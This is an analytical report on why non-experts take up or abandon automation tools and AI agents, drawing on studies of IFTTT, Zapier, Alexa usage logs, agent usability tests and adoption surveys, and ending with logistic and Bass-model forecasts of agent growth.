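IFTTT, short for "If This Then That", lets people write rules without code. The user picks a trigger from one service and an action from another, for example turning the living-room lights blue when it starts to rain. Users can publish their finished rules, called applets, for others to install. About 250,000 people signed up for IFTTT's private test in 2010. By August 2025 the service had served more than 32 million users, according to IFTTT (2025). That total includes people who tried it once and left.

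Mi, Qian and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Characterization of IFTTT*, collected every public applet they could find, once a week for six months. IFTTT gave each applet page a six-digit number, so they tried the numbers in turn. In March 2017 they found about 320,000 applets with 23 million installs. Users had written 98% of the applets, and more than 135,000 people had published at least one.

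Those installs were concentrated in a small share of applets. The top 1%, about 3,200 applets, had 84.1% of all installs, an average of around 6,000 each. The top 10% had 97.6%. The other 288,000 applets shared about 550,000 installs, an average of fewer than two each.

That data leaves out private applets. In *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020) examined 732 applets from the accounts of 28 active users. Every participant had at least one combination of trigger and action that no other participant used. Of the 396 different combinations, 251 occurred only once. Besides installing popular applets, these users made rules to suit their own homes, such as separate spoken phrases for bright light, reading and sleep.

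The 28 active users were hardly typical, though, because the researchers recruited them on home-automation forums and 27 were men. Even among people recruited there, 13 of the 41 who completed the study had fewer than the five applets it required. Half of the active users' rules only logged something or sent a notification. Adding a row to a spreadsheet, for example, is useful but much simpler than negotiating with an internet provider. About a third of the rules changed the state of a household device.

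An earlier service, Yahoo Pipes, let people combine and filter web feeds visually. Dinmore and Boylls (2010) examined more than 30,000 programs built with it and found that most users tried only a tiny fraction of what the tool allowed, so more features would not have helped them much.

Zapier sells a similar service, mainly to businesses. According to *Zapier Passes 1 Million Users, Thanks to You!* (Foster, 2016), it took four years to reach a million users, who had set up more than 4 million workflows, or "Zaps". The popular ones saved email attachments to online storage or copied new contacts into a mailing list. The longest had 56 steps and ran a *Seinfeld*-inspired text-message service. Together, the Zaps ran a little over a million tasks a day, so roughly three-quarters or more of the Zaps ever set up must have done nothing on a typical day.

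Zapier now says that more than 3.4 million businesses use it and that users have created over 25 million Zaps, its automated workflows. The company has succeeded, but 3.4 million is a small number after 14 years for a product that almost any business with an email account could use. Somebody still has to notice that a chore repeats, work out what should trigger the automation and connect the accounts.

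### Did Alexa owners stick to music and timers?

Voice assistants removed most of that work. The owner of an Amazon Echo speaker just talks to its assistant, Alexa. Amazon released the first Echo in late 2014, and by 2020 a quarter of US households had at least one Alexa device, according to internal Amazon figures that Techyes (2021) relays from Bloomberg. No other tool in this section reached so many homes so quickly.

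The common complaint about smart speakers is that people did very little with them once they owned one. In a typical account in Fortune (2022), the writer's household used its Echo for music, timers and news of package deliveries. Amazon's devices division was losing more than $5 billion a year at the time.

A direct test is possible because Google keeps a record of what people say to its assistant. In *Re-evaluating the Command-and-Control Paradigm in Conversational Search Interactions*, Trippas, Gallagher and Mackenzie (2024) paid 173 people for their records, which covered up to three years and contained 392,919 spoken requests. An automated classifier sorted the requests by subject.

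| Subject of the request | Share |
|---|---|
| Music and other audio, including "stop" and volume changes | 40.2% |
| Lights, televisions and other home devices | 26.5% |
| Alarms and timers | 5.6% |
| Weather | 5.4% |
| Factual questions | 5.4% |
| Jokes, greetings and other general talk | 4.9% |
| Time and date | 4.3% |
| Everything else | 7.7% |

The popular claim is wrong if taken literally. Music and timers made up about 46% of requests, and the claim leaves out home devices, the second-largest use. The split between music and timers is also rough, because the classifier counts "stop" as an audio request even though people also say it to alarms.

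The evidence supports the complaint behind the claim better than the claim itself. Most requests were short commands that the assistant could carry out in one step, and 55% of sessions contained only one interaction. Fewer than 2% of sessions included an answer taken from a web page, and 64 of the 173 people never received one.

According to Mozilla, a study led by Tawfiq Ammari of the University of Michigan collected about 259,000 commands from 170 owners of Alexa and Google Home devices between 2015 and 2017. The top three uses were playing music, searching by voice and controlling home devices. *He Is Just Like Me* (2020), a study of 18 families, found that the adults mostly used smart speakers for music and automation.

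These figures are shares of requests, so they can overstate how many people use a feature. A family that turns its lights on and off by voice twenty times a day adds far more to the totals than someone who asks one difficult question a week. The people in the largest study were also paid online workers, two-thirds of whom had a university degree, so many were probably comfortable with technology. For *Use of Intelligent Voice Assistants by Older Adults*, researchers put Echo speakers in seven homes of older people who rarely used digital devices, a group closer to non-expert users. Over three weeks these people mainly asked for information, and used timers and reminders less than the researchers expected. Seven homes are weak evidence, but they suggest that home automation was partly a hobby of technically minded people.

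For many Alexa owners, use levelled off early. In some years, 15% to 25% of people with a new Alexa device had stopped using it by the second week, according to Amazon planning documents cited in Anand's *Alexa, Why Are You Still Here?* (2021). Within three hours, new users had found half of the features they would ever use, according to a 2019 document described in Tom's Guide's *People quickly grow tired of Alexa, report claims*. Amazon called the documents outdated or inaccurate. A speaker has no menu to browse, and people probably stop guessing what else it can do after a few failed requests. Many of the 17 non-users in *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (2018) saw no use for a smart speaker or distrusted the companies that sell them.

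### How well do the patterns hold?

| Tool | Who could use it | Who did | Years | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet programming | Over 55 million US workers | Perhaps 10 million non-professionals who call themselves programmers | Over 30 | Learning to program |
| Firefox add-ons | Every Firefox user | A third to 85% | 17 | Knowing what to look for |
| IFTTT | Anyone with online accounts | 32 million people, counting those who left | 15 | Spotting a chore and breaking it into a rule |
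| Zapier | Any business with online accounts | 3.4 million businesses | 14 | The same, plus the price |
| Alexa | A quarter of US households | Most of them, for simple commands | 6 | Limited abilities, and not knowing what to ask |

Far more people had access to spreadsheet programming and rule-based services than used them. The pattern is weaker for browser extensions, which at their peak may have reached most Firefox users. Alexa owners did use their speakers, but only for a small part of what the speakers could do. The gap between access and use seems to depend on how much the user has to contribute. Writing a macro requires a plan, whereas someone installing an ad blocker only has to want fewer ads. Agents fit the pattern so far, since about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users were using OpenAI's agents in September 2026, although many more had access.

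A second common claim is that most people use automation that a few people write. Browser extensions support this best. They had 25,000 developers and 60 million daily users, or about 2,400 users per developer, though most developers had far fewer. On IFTTT, a few applets had most of the installs, but writing them was less concentrated. Well over 100,000 people had published an applet, and the most prolific 1% of them wrote 18% of the total. The active users whom Cobb and colleagues studied also wrote rules for themselves. For macros, the claim fits what Nardi and Miller saw in offices, but nobody has the numbers to prove it. It hardly applies to voice assistants, whose popular features came mostly from Amazon and Google.

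Automation tools are also often said to spread more through defaults than through features. For example, Amazon's shopping assistant is built into a store that people already visit, and more than 350 million shoppers used it in 12 months, according to Retail Dive (2026). That is more than ten times as many people as IFTTT has helped in its history. Mozilla left bundled add-ons out of its 85% figure, which is further evidence because it means that some add-ons had become popular without their users choosing them.

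But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a default. Far more people shop than want to connect their lights to a weather service, so the shopping assistant would have had an advantage anyway. Ad blockers reached millions of people without being a default, because people wanted the feature badly enough to look for it. And an Echo on the kitchen counter is always at hand, yet some owners stopped using theirs within two weeks. Defaults are good at getting people to try something once, but the evidence that they lead to regular or ambitious use is much weaker.

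### Where the comparison with agents fails

Agents are spreading much faster than rule-based services did. OpenAI's agents gained most of their 35 million weekly users between June and September 2026. IFTTT took 15 years to reach a smaller total, which includes people who stopped using it long ago. Part of the reason is that OpenAI could offer its agents inside an app that more than a billion people already used. The rest is probably that users don't have to break a chore into triggers and actions. A florist who would never have built an automation in Zapier can type "remind everyone who hasn't paid for their wedding flowers".

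Voice assistants are a reason for caution, because they also accepted plain language and people still mostly used them to play music and control lights. One explanation is that most people don't have many chores they want to hand over. Another is that the old assistants recognized fixed commands rather than ordinary speech. Ammari's team interviewed a man whose kitchen speaker didn't respond to "turn the light off", only to "turn the kitchen light off". Someone whose speaker fails at a request that simple is unlikely to ask it to book a holiday.

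Amazon has since replaced the old Alexa with Alexa+, which uses large language models and can carry out tasks with several steps. This makes a rough natural experiment, because many owners kept the same speaker. Amazon says that people interact with the new version more than twice as much and make more complex requests. They also complete three times as many purchases, according to Modern Retail (2026). Amazon has an interest in reporting growth and gives no starting figure for purchases, which may have been very low. Still, the reported changes support the second explanation, and the narrow use of the old assistants is probably a poor guide to what people will ask agents to do.

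The older tools are a better guide to the problem of checking results, which plain-language instructions do not solve. Many of their most popular uses had results that a person could check at a glance, such as a song playing, a light turning off or an advertisement disappearing. If something went wrong, the user noticed at once and lost very little.

Even a rule that anyone can read may not behave as its author expects, and an agent has no such rule to read beforehand. Mi and colleagues describe a user who has an applet that adds a row to a spreadsheet whenever an email arrives, and who has also set the spreadsheet to send an email whenever it changes. Each instruction is harmless alone, but together they create an endless loop. IFTTT can't detect the loop because half of it is outside its system.

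Users of the older tools also helped one another. When thousands of people run the same applet or ad blocker, one person's report of a fault can lead to a fix for everyone. An agent handling a retired teacher's internet bill works out its steps for that one task, so no other customer has tried them. Skills and plugins are an exception, because many people use the same ones.

Amazon and Google both let users review everything their voice assistants had recorded. About 70% of the people Ammari's team surveyed knew that this history existed, but only about 11% had ever viewed or deleted an entry. Not checking does little harm when the history consists of requests to turn off the kitchen light, but an agent's history might include a new two-year contract.

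## What makes non-experts take up agents or stay away?

Many more people have access to an agent than use one, so lack of access can't fully explain why people stay away. Uptake also seems to depend on an agent's price, where it appears on the screen, how hard it is to use, people's worries about money and data, and whether they try again after a first attempt. The evidence is uneven. Company records are informative about access, and there is one careful study of usability, but much of the rest comes from polls and leaks.

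### Access and price

Companies have mostly released agents to their highest-paying customers first, partly because agents are expensive to run. An always-on assistant may use computing power for much of the day, while a chatbot uses it only when answering. Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, described dots as "on the compute heavy side" (Forlini, 2026, *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*).

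The best evidence that wider access brings in users comes from Comet. In the study by Yang and colleagues, 60% of adopters came after the general release, in 21 of the 106 days, at about six times the earlier daily rate. Most of these newcomers hadn't been able to get Comet before, since people who gained access on 2 October made up 54% of all adopters.

Those people were 67% of Comet's users but made only 33% of the requests to its agent, so wider access increased the number of users faster than the number of requests.

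The October release removed the fee and the access restrictions on the same day, so the Comet figures are weak evidence about price, though they are strong evidence about access. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Perplexity's choice of whom to admit first also affected the comparison between early and late users.

In December, OpenAI moved dots from a plan starting at $100 a month to one at $20, a change it credits to efficiency gains. It now sends easier tasks to smaller models. By its own measurements, its newer model GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the more challenging everyday tasks, Forlini reports. Competition probably helped too, since Meta offers Muse for free. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that starting with a limited release would also help the company learn how people use dots.

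Access can also shrink. Grok Bot, the personal agent that SpaceX introduced in August 2026, had 800,000 paid weekly users by early November (Osmonbekov, *Grok Bot is growing fast*, 2026). Elon Musk then called its costs "unsustainably high relative to revenue" and suggested that the company was cutting the computing power behind it. *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that one customer had used up an allowance four days early. OpenAI also loses money, so $20 dots depend partly on its investors continuing to cover the losses.

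### Does it help to be inside an app people already open?

People can start using an agent inside a familiar app without having to hear about it, find it, install it or create an account. Ortiz, a technology reporter who had long doubted that agents were useful, started using dots after randomly tapping a tab in ChatGPT's phone app. The December redesign moved dots to the bar at the bottom of the screen for Plus and Pro users, and many more people may start using them this way. OpenAI also plans to turn dots on by default for enterprise teams in January 2027.

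The launch figures support this idea less than one might expect. OpenAI put ChatGPT Work into its existing apps on 9 July, and less than two weeks later its agents had passed 10 million weekly users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). That was a gain of about 5 million since the start of the month, from a worldwide audience of roughly a billion. Muse, which most people had to install, reached 5 million downloads in 22 days in the United States alone. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*, cites data showing that only 23 apps had ever achieved such uptake.

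However, Muse was also free, and Webrazzi's *Meta'nın yapay zeka agent'ı Muse, 22 günde 5 milyon indirmeyi aştı* (2026) attributes part of Muse's growth to heavy advertising. Meta may have used advertising to get the attention that OpenAI gets from a well-placed button. Muse also works through WhatsApp, so the weekly figure may include people who never installed the separate app.

Users can overlook an agent even when it is inside a popular app. OpenAI's 2025 ChatGPT agent was part of ChatGPT, yet some users didn't know it existed, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*. Putting an agent in a popular app very likely helps people try it, as it did with older automation tools, but the size of the effect is unknown. A provider could measure it by showing the agent's button to a random half of its users.

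### The study behind "Why Johnny Can't Use Agents"

Some people who find an agent then struggle to use it. The most detailed study of this problem is *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, by Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University. They first reviewed 102 products that companies marketed to general users as AI agents. The advertised uses fell into three overlapping groups: operating other software for the user, creating things such as slides or websites, and doing research or making recommendations.

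The researchers then prepared three tasks, one for each group, and watched 31 people make two attempts each. They used Operator, OpenAI's early web agent, or Manus, a general-purpose agent that shows its computer screen beside the chat. Seven people did the same task with both agents. Each person had 20 minutes per task and thought aloud over a video call. None had used an agent before, though most used chatbots often.

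Most participants completed their tasks reasonably well and liked the agents. They rated the agents on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored out of 100.

| Task | Operator's average score | Manus's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plan a three-day holiday | 88.8 | 78.0 |
| Decide how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development | 84.2 | 71.2 |
| Make slides for a ten-minute talk | 69.8 | 90.6 |

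Each average comes from only 9 to 13 people, so the differences between the products are rough estimates. The observations, which the researchers grouped into five barriers, are more useful than the scores.

Many participants misunderstood what an agent could do. Some typed only the first step of a task, planning to give the next one later, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. Others thought they had to get a long first instruction exactly right, a worry the researchers call "prompt gambling". When Operator asked one participant to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides, the participant thought they now had to make the slides themselves.

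Participants also had to trust the agents before they had a reason to. Some didn't want to give a new product their Google password. One complained that the agent chose accommodation without asking whether they wanted one bed or two.

People differed in how closely they wanted to work with an agent, and neither product adjusted well to this. Some wanted to shape every slide, while others only wanted the finished deck. Several asked for a pause or stop button, and some thought starting again would be quicker than getting one slide corrected. One participant who knew little about bats received a deck of mostly bat photographs, which would have suited an expert.

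Users found communicating with the agents tiring. The agents produced long activity logs that made the important steps hard to find, and users struggled to put their preferences into words. Choosing a flight might depend on price, departure time, number of stops and a frequent-flyer account, and many people preferred to pick the flight themselves.

Finally, the agents were poor at recognising their own failures. Operator often froze without giving an error message when a slide-making website blocked it. Manus recommended courses that didn't exist. Of the 31 participants, 14 ran into at least one operational error, and some blamed themselves or their computer's security settings.

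The study is good evidence that these difficulties exist, but it doesn't show how many people they drive away, because no participant was deciding whether to keep or pay for an agent. It may well understate the difficulties of non-experts, because the participants were relatively young, lived in the United States and already used chatbots often, and the researchers had checked beforehand that the tasks were simple and doable. Novelty may also have raised the scores. The study didn't compare using an agent with using a chatbot or doing the task by hand, so it doesn't show how much of the trouble is specific to agents.

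### What has changed since Operator and Manus

Several of the participants' complaints have now been addressed in at least one product. According to Ortiz, Dots have a new activity view where users can monitor, stop or redirect a task. Dots can also sign in to websites with saved passwords, which should mean fewer confusing requests to take over the browser. In *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026), SpaceXAI shows an interface built around short status messages, which are much easier to read than a log of every click. One example is a note that 14 receipts have arrived and a taxi receipt is still missing.

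The biggest change is that newer agents can start work without a prompt. Ortiz set up dots without typing a request and began receiving useful observations. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) also describes an agent that suggests ideas. Suggestions help people who don't know what to ask for, but they make the trust problem harder, because the agent can't suggest much without access to someone's email or calendar.

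Shome and colleagues argue that better models won't remove the need to delegate, oversee, intervene and recover from mistakes. They are probably right about the flight, since no model can take account of a preference that the user hasn't expressed or otherwise shown. The frozen slide websites look more like an ordinary product fault that later versions can fix. Their five barriers are therefore still worth testing, but their error rate of 14 in 31 is weak evidence about dots or Muse.

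### Why willingness predicts use poorly

Polls about trust may overstate how many more people would use an agent than already do. In the Channel V Media survey that Rijo describes, 8% of American adults used agents, while 40% would hand over at least one everyday task from a list of unknown length. But no single task drew more than about one person in eight. Booking a restaurant got 12%, buying groceries 11%, managing a smart home 10% and buying a car 5%.

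Although 40% of adults chose at least one task to delegate, at most 33% chose any of the three most popular, so at least 7% chose only less popular ones. People disagree about what to delegate, so an agent that does one task well will appeal to far fewer than 40%. Only 18% called agents a good idea, and 41% weren't sure.

Asking people whether they would use an agent also leaves out most of what has to happen before they do. Suppose 120 of every 1,000 adults would let an agent book a restaurant. If a third of them have an agent, half of those book a table in a given month, and half of those remember to use the agent, ten people use it. These proportions are invented, but they show how 12% willingness could lead to 1% monthly use even if everyone answered truthfully. Respondents may also be imagining an agent that works perfectly, and saying yes doesn't commit them to anything.

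Surveys can also underestimate use, because a person who rejects the idea of an agent may use one without much thought when it appears in an app and finds a refund. Webster (2026) reports in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?* that experience with AI helps to predict who is ready to hand over control first. If experience builds trust, polls of people who have never used an agent will underestimate later use. But it may instead be that trusting people are the first to try AI. To test this properly, researchers would need to ask people what they would delegate and then follow them for a year.

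### Trust over money and data

Surveys are more informative about which tasks worry people. In the SEON poll, half of American adults were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details, even for a purchase they had requested. Discomfort ranged from 34% among Millennials to 65% among Boomers, according to Bacudo. Only 15% would share financial information with an agent, and 32% would share nothing. About 43% weren't confident they could tell whether an agent's request for information or account access was legitimate.

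PYMNTS's *Consumers Want AI to Shop With Them, Not for Them* (2026) reports the same division in a May survey. People welcomed help finding and comparing products but wanted more control over payments and decisions they couldn't undo. SEON has a reason to emphasise fear, but Channel V Media has the opposite incentive, and its results also show willingness falling as the stakes rise.

Comet's records fit this pattern, since the most common shopping task was searching for and filtering products. But people look at many more products than they buy even without an agent, so this doesn't prove distrust. The evidence that people hesitate to trust agents with money is fairly strong. Still, someone who refuses to share a card can let an agent sort their email, and there is only weak evidence that this hesitation stops people from using agents at all.

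Much of the hesitation may be about what happens after a mistake. Half of SEON's respondents said human support would increase their trust, and 42% chose the ability to reverse errors. A provider can offer both without improving its model. OpenAI's new Wallet feature requires approval before each purchase, which may also reassure people. However, 23% of SEON's respondents said nothing would increase their trust.

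### Who tries an agent and stops?

The clearest case of people abandoning an agent is ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025. Its weekly use peaked around the launch at about four million paying subscribers, or 11% of the people who paid for ChatGPT, according to The Information's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?*. A few months later, it had fewer than one million weekly users. OpenAI had hoped that 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users would use the agent, but only 0.6% did at its peak.

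The figures come from one unnamed person with knowledge of the project, who said that people didn't quite know what to do with an agent that could use any website. The Decoder also cites problems with speed, reliability and security. Some of the three million lost weekly users may still have used the agent occasionally, since someone who books a trip every few months would be missing from most weekly counts. Launch publicity also attracts people who only want to see what a product does. Still, the agent would have kept more users if many people had found it useful every week, and OpenAI eventually withdrew it.

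It is too early to say whether Muse will do better. By early October more than three million people were prompting it at least once a week, according to The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Muse was then about three weeks old, so many of them had probably used it for less than two weeks. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 22 October, but the number of accounts can rise even if most of those people have stopped using Muse.

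The same leak shows a new difficulty in measuring retention. More than four million people used Muse in some way each week, so up to a quarter of them gave it no prompt. Some may have been reading suggestions it had sent them. It is hard to tell from a weekly count whether these people are regular users or just haven't turned off notifications yet.

People who keep using an agent tend to return to the same kind of task, as Yang and colleagues found among Comet users over the short term. When users did switch, they were more likely to move to productivity, learning or media. Over the whole study, travel and media lost share to productivity, learning and career tasks. Someone may try an agent on a holiday itinerary because it makes a good demonstration, but most people plan few holidays, whereas documents, coursework and email come up every week.

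Regular users don't necessarily give up the older tools. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, a later analysis by jeremyzyang, matched people who adopted Perplexity Computer, another of the company's agents, with similar people who hadn't and compared how their behaviour changed. The adopters went on to make more ordinary Perplexity searches a day than the others. Matching can't fully rule out that they searched more because they had become busier.

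The reasons people try an agent may differ from the reasons they keep using it. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) compared Microsoft engineers who tried such agents with everyone who could have tried them, and found that the factors that predicted first use did not predict continued use. Engineers are a poor proxy for non-experts, but ChatGPT agent also had trouble keeping users. Four million people tried it in a week, and most didn't find a weekly use for it.

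### When does an agent pay for a small firm?

The owner of a small firm can adopt an agent without asking anyone and has plenty of paperwork to give it. The closest evidence on how owners behave again comes from Comet, where a classifier inferred users' occupations from their requests.

| Occupation group | Share of Comet users | Share of agent adopters | Share of agent requests |
|---|---|---|---|
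| Management and entrepreneurship | 6.5% | 7.6% | 9.0% |
| Marketing and sales | 7.2% | 8.9% | 10.5% |
| Hospitality, events and tourism | 2.5% | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| Construction | 2.3% | 2.2% | 1.6% |

Managers and entrepreneurs were more likely than the average Comet user to try the agent, and those who tried it used it more than other adopters did. People in hospitality were even more likely to try it but made relatively few requests, perhaps because they spend less of the day at a computer. The study left out enterprise accounts, but the managers and entrepreneurs group still includes managers at large companies, so the table is only weak evidence about small firms.

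Whether an agent is worthwhile depends heavily on how much of its work the owner has to check. Suppose a florist spends ten hours a month answering 200 routine messages, at three minutes each, and values their time at $30 an hour. If an agent drafts the replies and the florist spends a minute reading each one, the florist saves 6 hours and 40 minutes, worth $200. If the agent sends the replies unread, the florist saves the full ten hours, worth $300.

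Skipping the checks therefore gains the florist $100 a month, but only makes sense if the mistakes the checks would have caught cost less than that. One $400 refund for a missed wedding delivery every four months would cancel the gain, even before counting business lost from customers who hear about it. A large retailer can absorb such an error more easily than a shop that depends on recommendations.

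Set-up also takes time. If connecting the calendar, the order book and the message accounts takes ten hours, the florist who checks every reply needs about six weeks to save that much time. A firm with no technical staff also has nobody to ask when the agent stops working. Some participants in the usability study couldn't tell whether a failure was their own fault, and a florist with the same doubt just before a wedding will probably go back to answering messages by hand. Hosted agents reduce this problem because the provider maintains the software, but the owner still has to notice wrong bookings.

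An agent's mistakes do the least harm in work that customers never see, such as sorting receipts or comparing suppliers' prices. The owner usually loses some time or pays slightly more, and can often correct the mistake before anyone else finds out.

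## How fast will agents spread from here?

OpenAI counted 10 million users of its agents on 21 July 2026 and more than 35 million on 29 September. Those two counts fit very different forecasts, because how far growth goes depends on how many people would ever adopt agents, and that number is almost impossible to estimate from early counts. The histories of ChatGPT and of older automation tools are more helpful, though they still leave a wide range of possible outcomes.

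### The logistic curve and the Bass model

Successful products tend to spread along an S-curve, with a slow start, a fast middle and a levelling off. The simplest formula for such a path is the logistic curve:

N(t) = M / (1 + e^(−r(t − h)))

N(t) is the number of users at time t, and M is the ceiling that number approaches. The growth rate r determines how steep the curve is, h is the time when the number of users reaches half the ceiling, and e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718. While N(t) is small compared with M, growth is almost exponential, so the number of users doubles at regular intervals. Growth slows as fewer non-users remain.

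In a logistic curve, people adopt only because others already have. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, also allowed for people who adopt without that influence, for instance after seeing an advertisement. The Bass model gives the number of new adopters per unit of time, n(t), usually per year:

n(t) = (p + q × N(t)/M) × (M − N(t))

N(t) is the number of people who have adopted by time t, and M − N(t) is the number who have yet to adopt. Each remaining person adopts at the rate in the first bracket. The coefficient of innovation, p, represents outside influence and stays constant as more people adopt. The coefficient of imitation, q, represents the influence of existing adopters, so the formula multiplies it by their share of the ceiling, N(t)/M. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve, with r equal to q.

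Suppose 1,000 people in a town would eventually buy a product, with p at 0.01 and q at 0.4. At launch, sales run at 10 a year, all because of outside influence. When 500 people own it, sales run at (0.01 + 0.2) × 500, or 105 a year, nearly all from imitation. When 900 own it, sales are down to 37 a year.

Bass tested the model on eleven kinds of durable consumer goods and found that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. The review *Diffusion of New Products* describes the same pattern in many products and countries. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of notes on marketing research, reports that reviews of past products found average values of p from 0.0007 to 0.03 and average values of q from 0.38 to 0.53.

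If p and q are yearly rates, a product reaches half its ceiling after ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The typical values give between 5 and 17 years.

Those averages probably overstate how well new products spread. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn warn in *The Bass Model* of a "success bias", because researchers have mostly collected sales figures for products that succeeded. The basic model also covers only first purchases, so it would still count someone who tried an agent once and then dropped out of the weekly figures, as most users of ChatGPT agent did.

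### Everyone by April 2027?

OpenAI's count of agent users grew 3.5-fold in 70 days. If the growth was exponential, the count doubled about every 39 days. At that rate, it would rise from 35 million to 1.2 billion, the number of weekly ChatGPT users, by mid-April 2027. It would pass the world's population around the beginning of August, so growth must slow before then.

The second date shows why the first isn't a forecast, since exponential growth has no ceiling. A less obvious problem with the 39 days is that the growth came in a jump. The count was over 5 million on 2 June and, going by 鲍's report, only slightly higher at the start of July. It then doubled in three weeks, after OpenAI offered ChatGPT Work to existing ChatGPT users.

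OpenAI can introduce the new mode to its existing users only once, and those who were curious about agents tried it in July or August. The company can launch something else, as it did with dots, but the size of the next jump will depend on the product. Average growth over a period that includes a jump is therefore of little use for predicting growth afterward.

The typical values of q support the same conclusion. Logistic curves through the two counts need a growth rate of about 7 a year, which is 13 to 18 times the usual coefficient of imitation. Either people copied their friends' use of agents at a nearly unprecedented speed, or much of the summer's growth came from outside influence, such as new buttons, free allowances and press coverage. Outside influence seems to explain most of the growth better, since few people can see whether a friend uses an agent.

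### The same two counts with different ceilings

A logistic curve has three unknowns (the ceiling, the growth rate and the halfway date). The two counts can determine only two of these, so any ceiling above 35 million fits the counts exactly. With a ceiling of 300 million, OpenAI's agents would reach half of that about 105 days after 29 September, in mid-January 2027. With a ceiling of 1 billion, they would reach half after about 182 days, at the end of March.

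The table adds two other curves through the same counts, the exponential and a Bass curve with a ceiling of 300 million. This Bass curve has no imitation (q = 0), so all the growth comes from outside influence.

| Date | Logistic, ceiling 300 million | Logistic, ceiling 1 billion | Exponential, no ceiling | Outside influence only, ceiling 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2026 | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
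| 25 August 2026 | 19.0 million | 18.8 million | 18.7 million | 22.8 million |
| 29 September 2026 | 35 million | 35 million | 35 million | 35 million |
| 5 December 2026 | 97 million | 110 million | 116 million | 57 million |
| 31 March 2027 | 245 million | 506 million | 926 million | 91 million |
| 30 June 2027 | 289 million | 844 million | 4.7 billion | 114 million |

The count of about 20 million from late August does little to distinguish the curves. The two logistic curves differ by less than 0.2 million on 25 August, which is smaller than the rounding in the report. The curve without imitation fits the count slightly less well, but not badly enough to rule it out. It reaches half of its 300 million ceiling in mid-December 2027, eleven months later than the logistic curve with the same ceiling.

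By early December the curves are far enough apart that a new count would help show which one fits, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published one. At its briefing on dots that month, it told reporters how many people use ChatGPT and how many pay for it, according to DoNews. OpenAI celebrated each additional million in July, so it would probably have announced 100 million if it had reached that number. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that growth has slowed since September.

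Lilien and colleagues say fitting the Bass model takes at least four observations, and even then they advise forecasters to estimate the ceiling from other information. ChatGPT's history shows why. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) puts its weekly users at just under 400 million in January 2025 and nearly 800 million in August. In February 2026 it had 900 million. A logistic curve through those three counts levels off at about 920 million, but OpenAI reported 1 billion in July and 1.2 billion in September.

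An analyst who drew that curve in February, using three counts for a product more than three years old, would have been wrong within five months. A later analyst could easily make the opposite mistake by assuming that growth would continue at the pace of that summer, when ChatGPT added 200 million users. ChatGPT still had 1.2 billion weekly users on 2 November, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), and the December figure was again "more than 1.2 billion".

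### How high could the ceiling be?

Lilien and colleagues suggest estimating the ceiling on adoption from a survey of long-term purchase intentions. This is unlikely to work well for agents, because polls of people's willingness to use them have predicted actual use poorly. Comparing agents with products that have already spread further is safer, although choosing those products requires judgment.

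ChatGPT's growth is the natural comparison for fast spread, because OpenAI offers its agents to the same people in the same app. ChatGPT gained roughly 50 million weekly users each month in the first half of 2025. If OpenAI's agents gained users at that pace from the end of September 2026, they would have about 785 million by the end of 2027.

That would be remarkable, because most people came to ChatGPT for things that don't need an agent, such as finding out how long to boil an egg. In a late 2025 poll by Epoch AI and Blue Rose Research, 58% of American AI users had looked up information with AI in the past week, 32% had got help with writing and 30% had asked for advice.

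The adoption of older automation tools suggests a lower ceiling. About one in nine American computer users described their work as programming but weren't professional programmers, and the same share of ChatGPT's users would be about 130 million people. Browser extensions, which require much less from the user, probably levelled off at between a third and a half of Firefox users, which would be 400 to 600 million of ChatGPT's users. Agents are easier to instruct than a spreadsheet but harder to trust than an ad blocker, so a reasonable ceiling for OpenAI's agents in their present form is between 130 million and 600 million weekly users. That ceiling would rise if ChatGPT's audience grew.

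In the United States, the number of chatbot users may be a tighter limit. The share of registered voters who used AI tools at least once or twice a week went from 36.5% in early summer 2025 to 38.9% in November, which Epoch AI calls essentially flat. About half of adults still did not use chatbots in February 2026. People aged 65 and over used AI in late 2025 at about the rate they had used the internet in 2007. Agents can reach some non-users through WhatsApp or a kitchen speaker, but people who have never seen a reason to use a chatbot are unlikely to adopt an always-on assistant next year.

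### The case for an agent for everyone

Meta has the most ambitious public plan. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote, "Everyone will have an exceptionally capable personal agent" (quoted in Ortutay). He treats wide access as a matter of principle because he proposes individual empowerment as the source of prosperity. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), he told investors that the company expects Muse to serve billions of people and is building the capacity for more than a billion over the next few years.

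The best argument for this view is that nearly everything that kept older tools from spreading is gone or shrinking. Users don't need to learn a programming language or break a chore into rules. Most will pay nothing, since Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on purchases that Muse helps to make. They don't need to look for an agent, because Meta's apps already have 3.64 billion daily users. The models also improve without any effort from the user, and Zuckerberg said that a better one, Muse Wonder, had increased both usage and retention.

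Early results support some of this. The people who set up Muse in its first six weeks amount to about 3% of adults in the United States and Canada. About 25% of them use it on any given day. Zuckerberg said that was more than twice the starting level for Threads, Meta's text-based social network.

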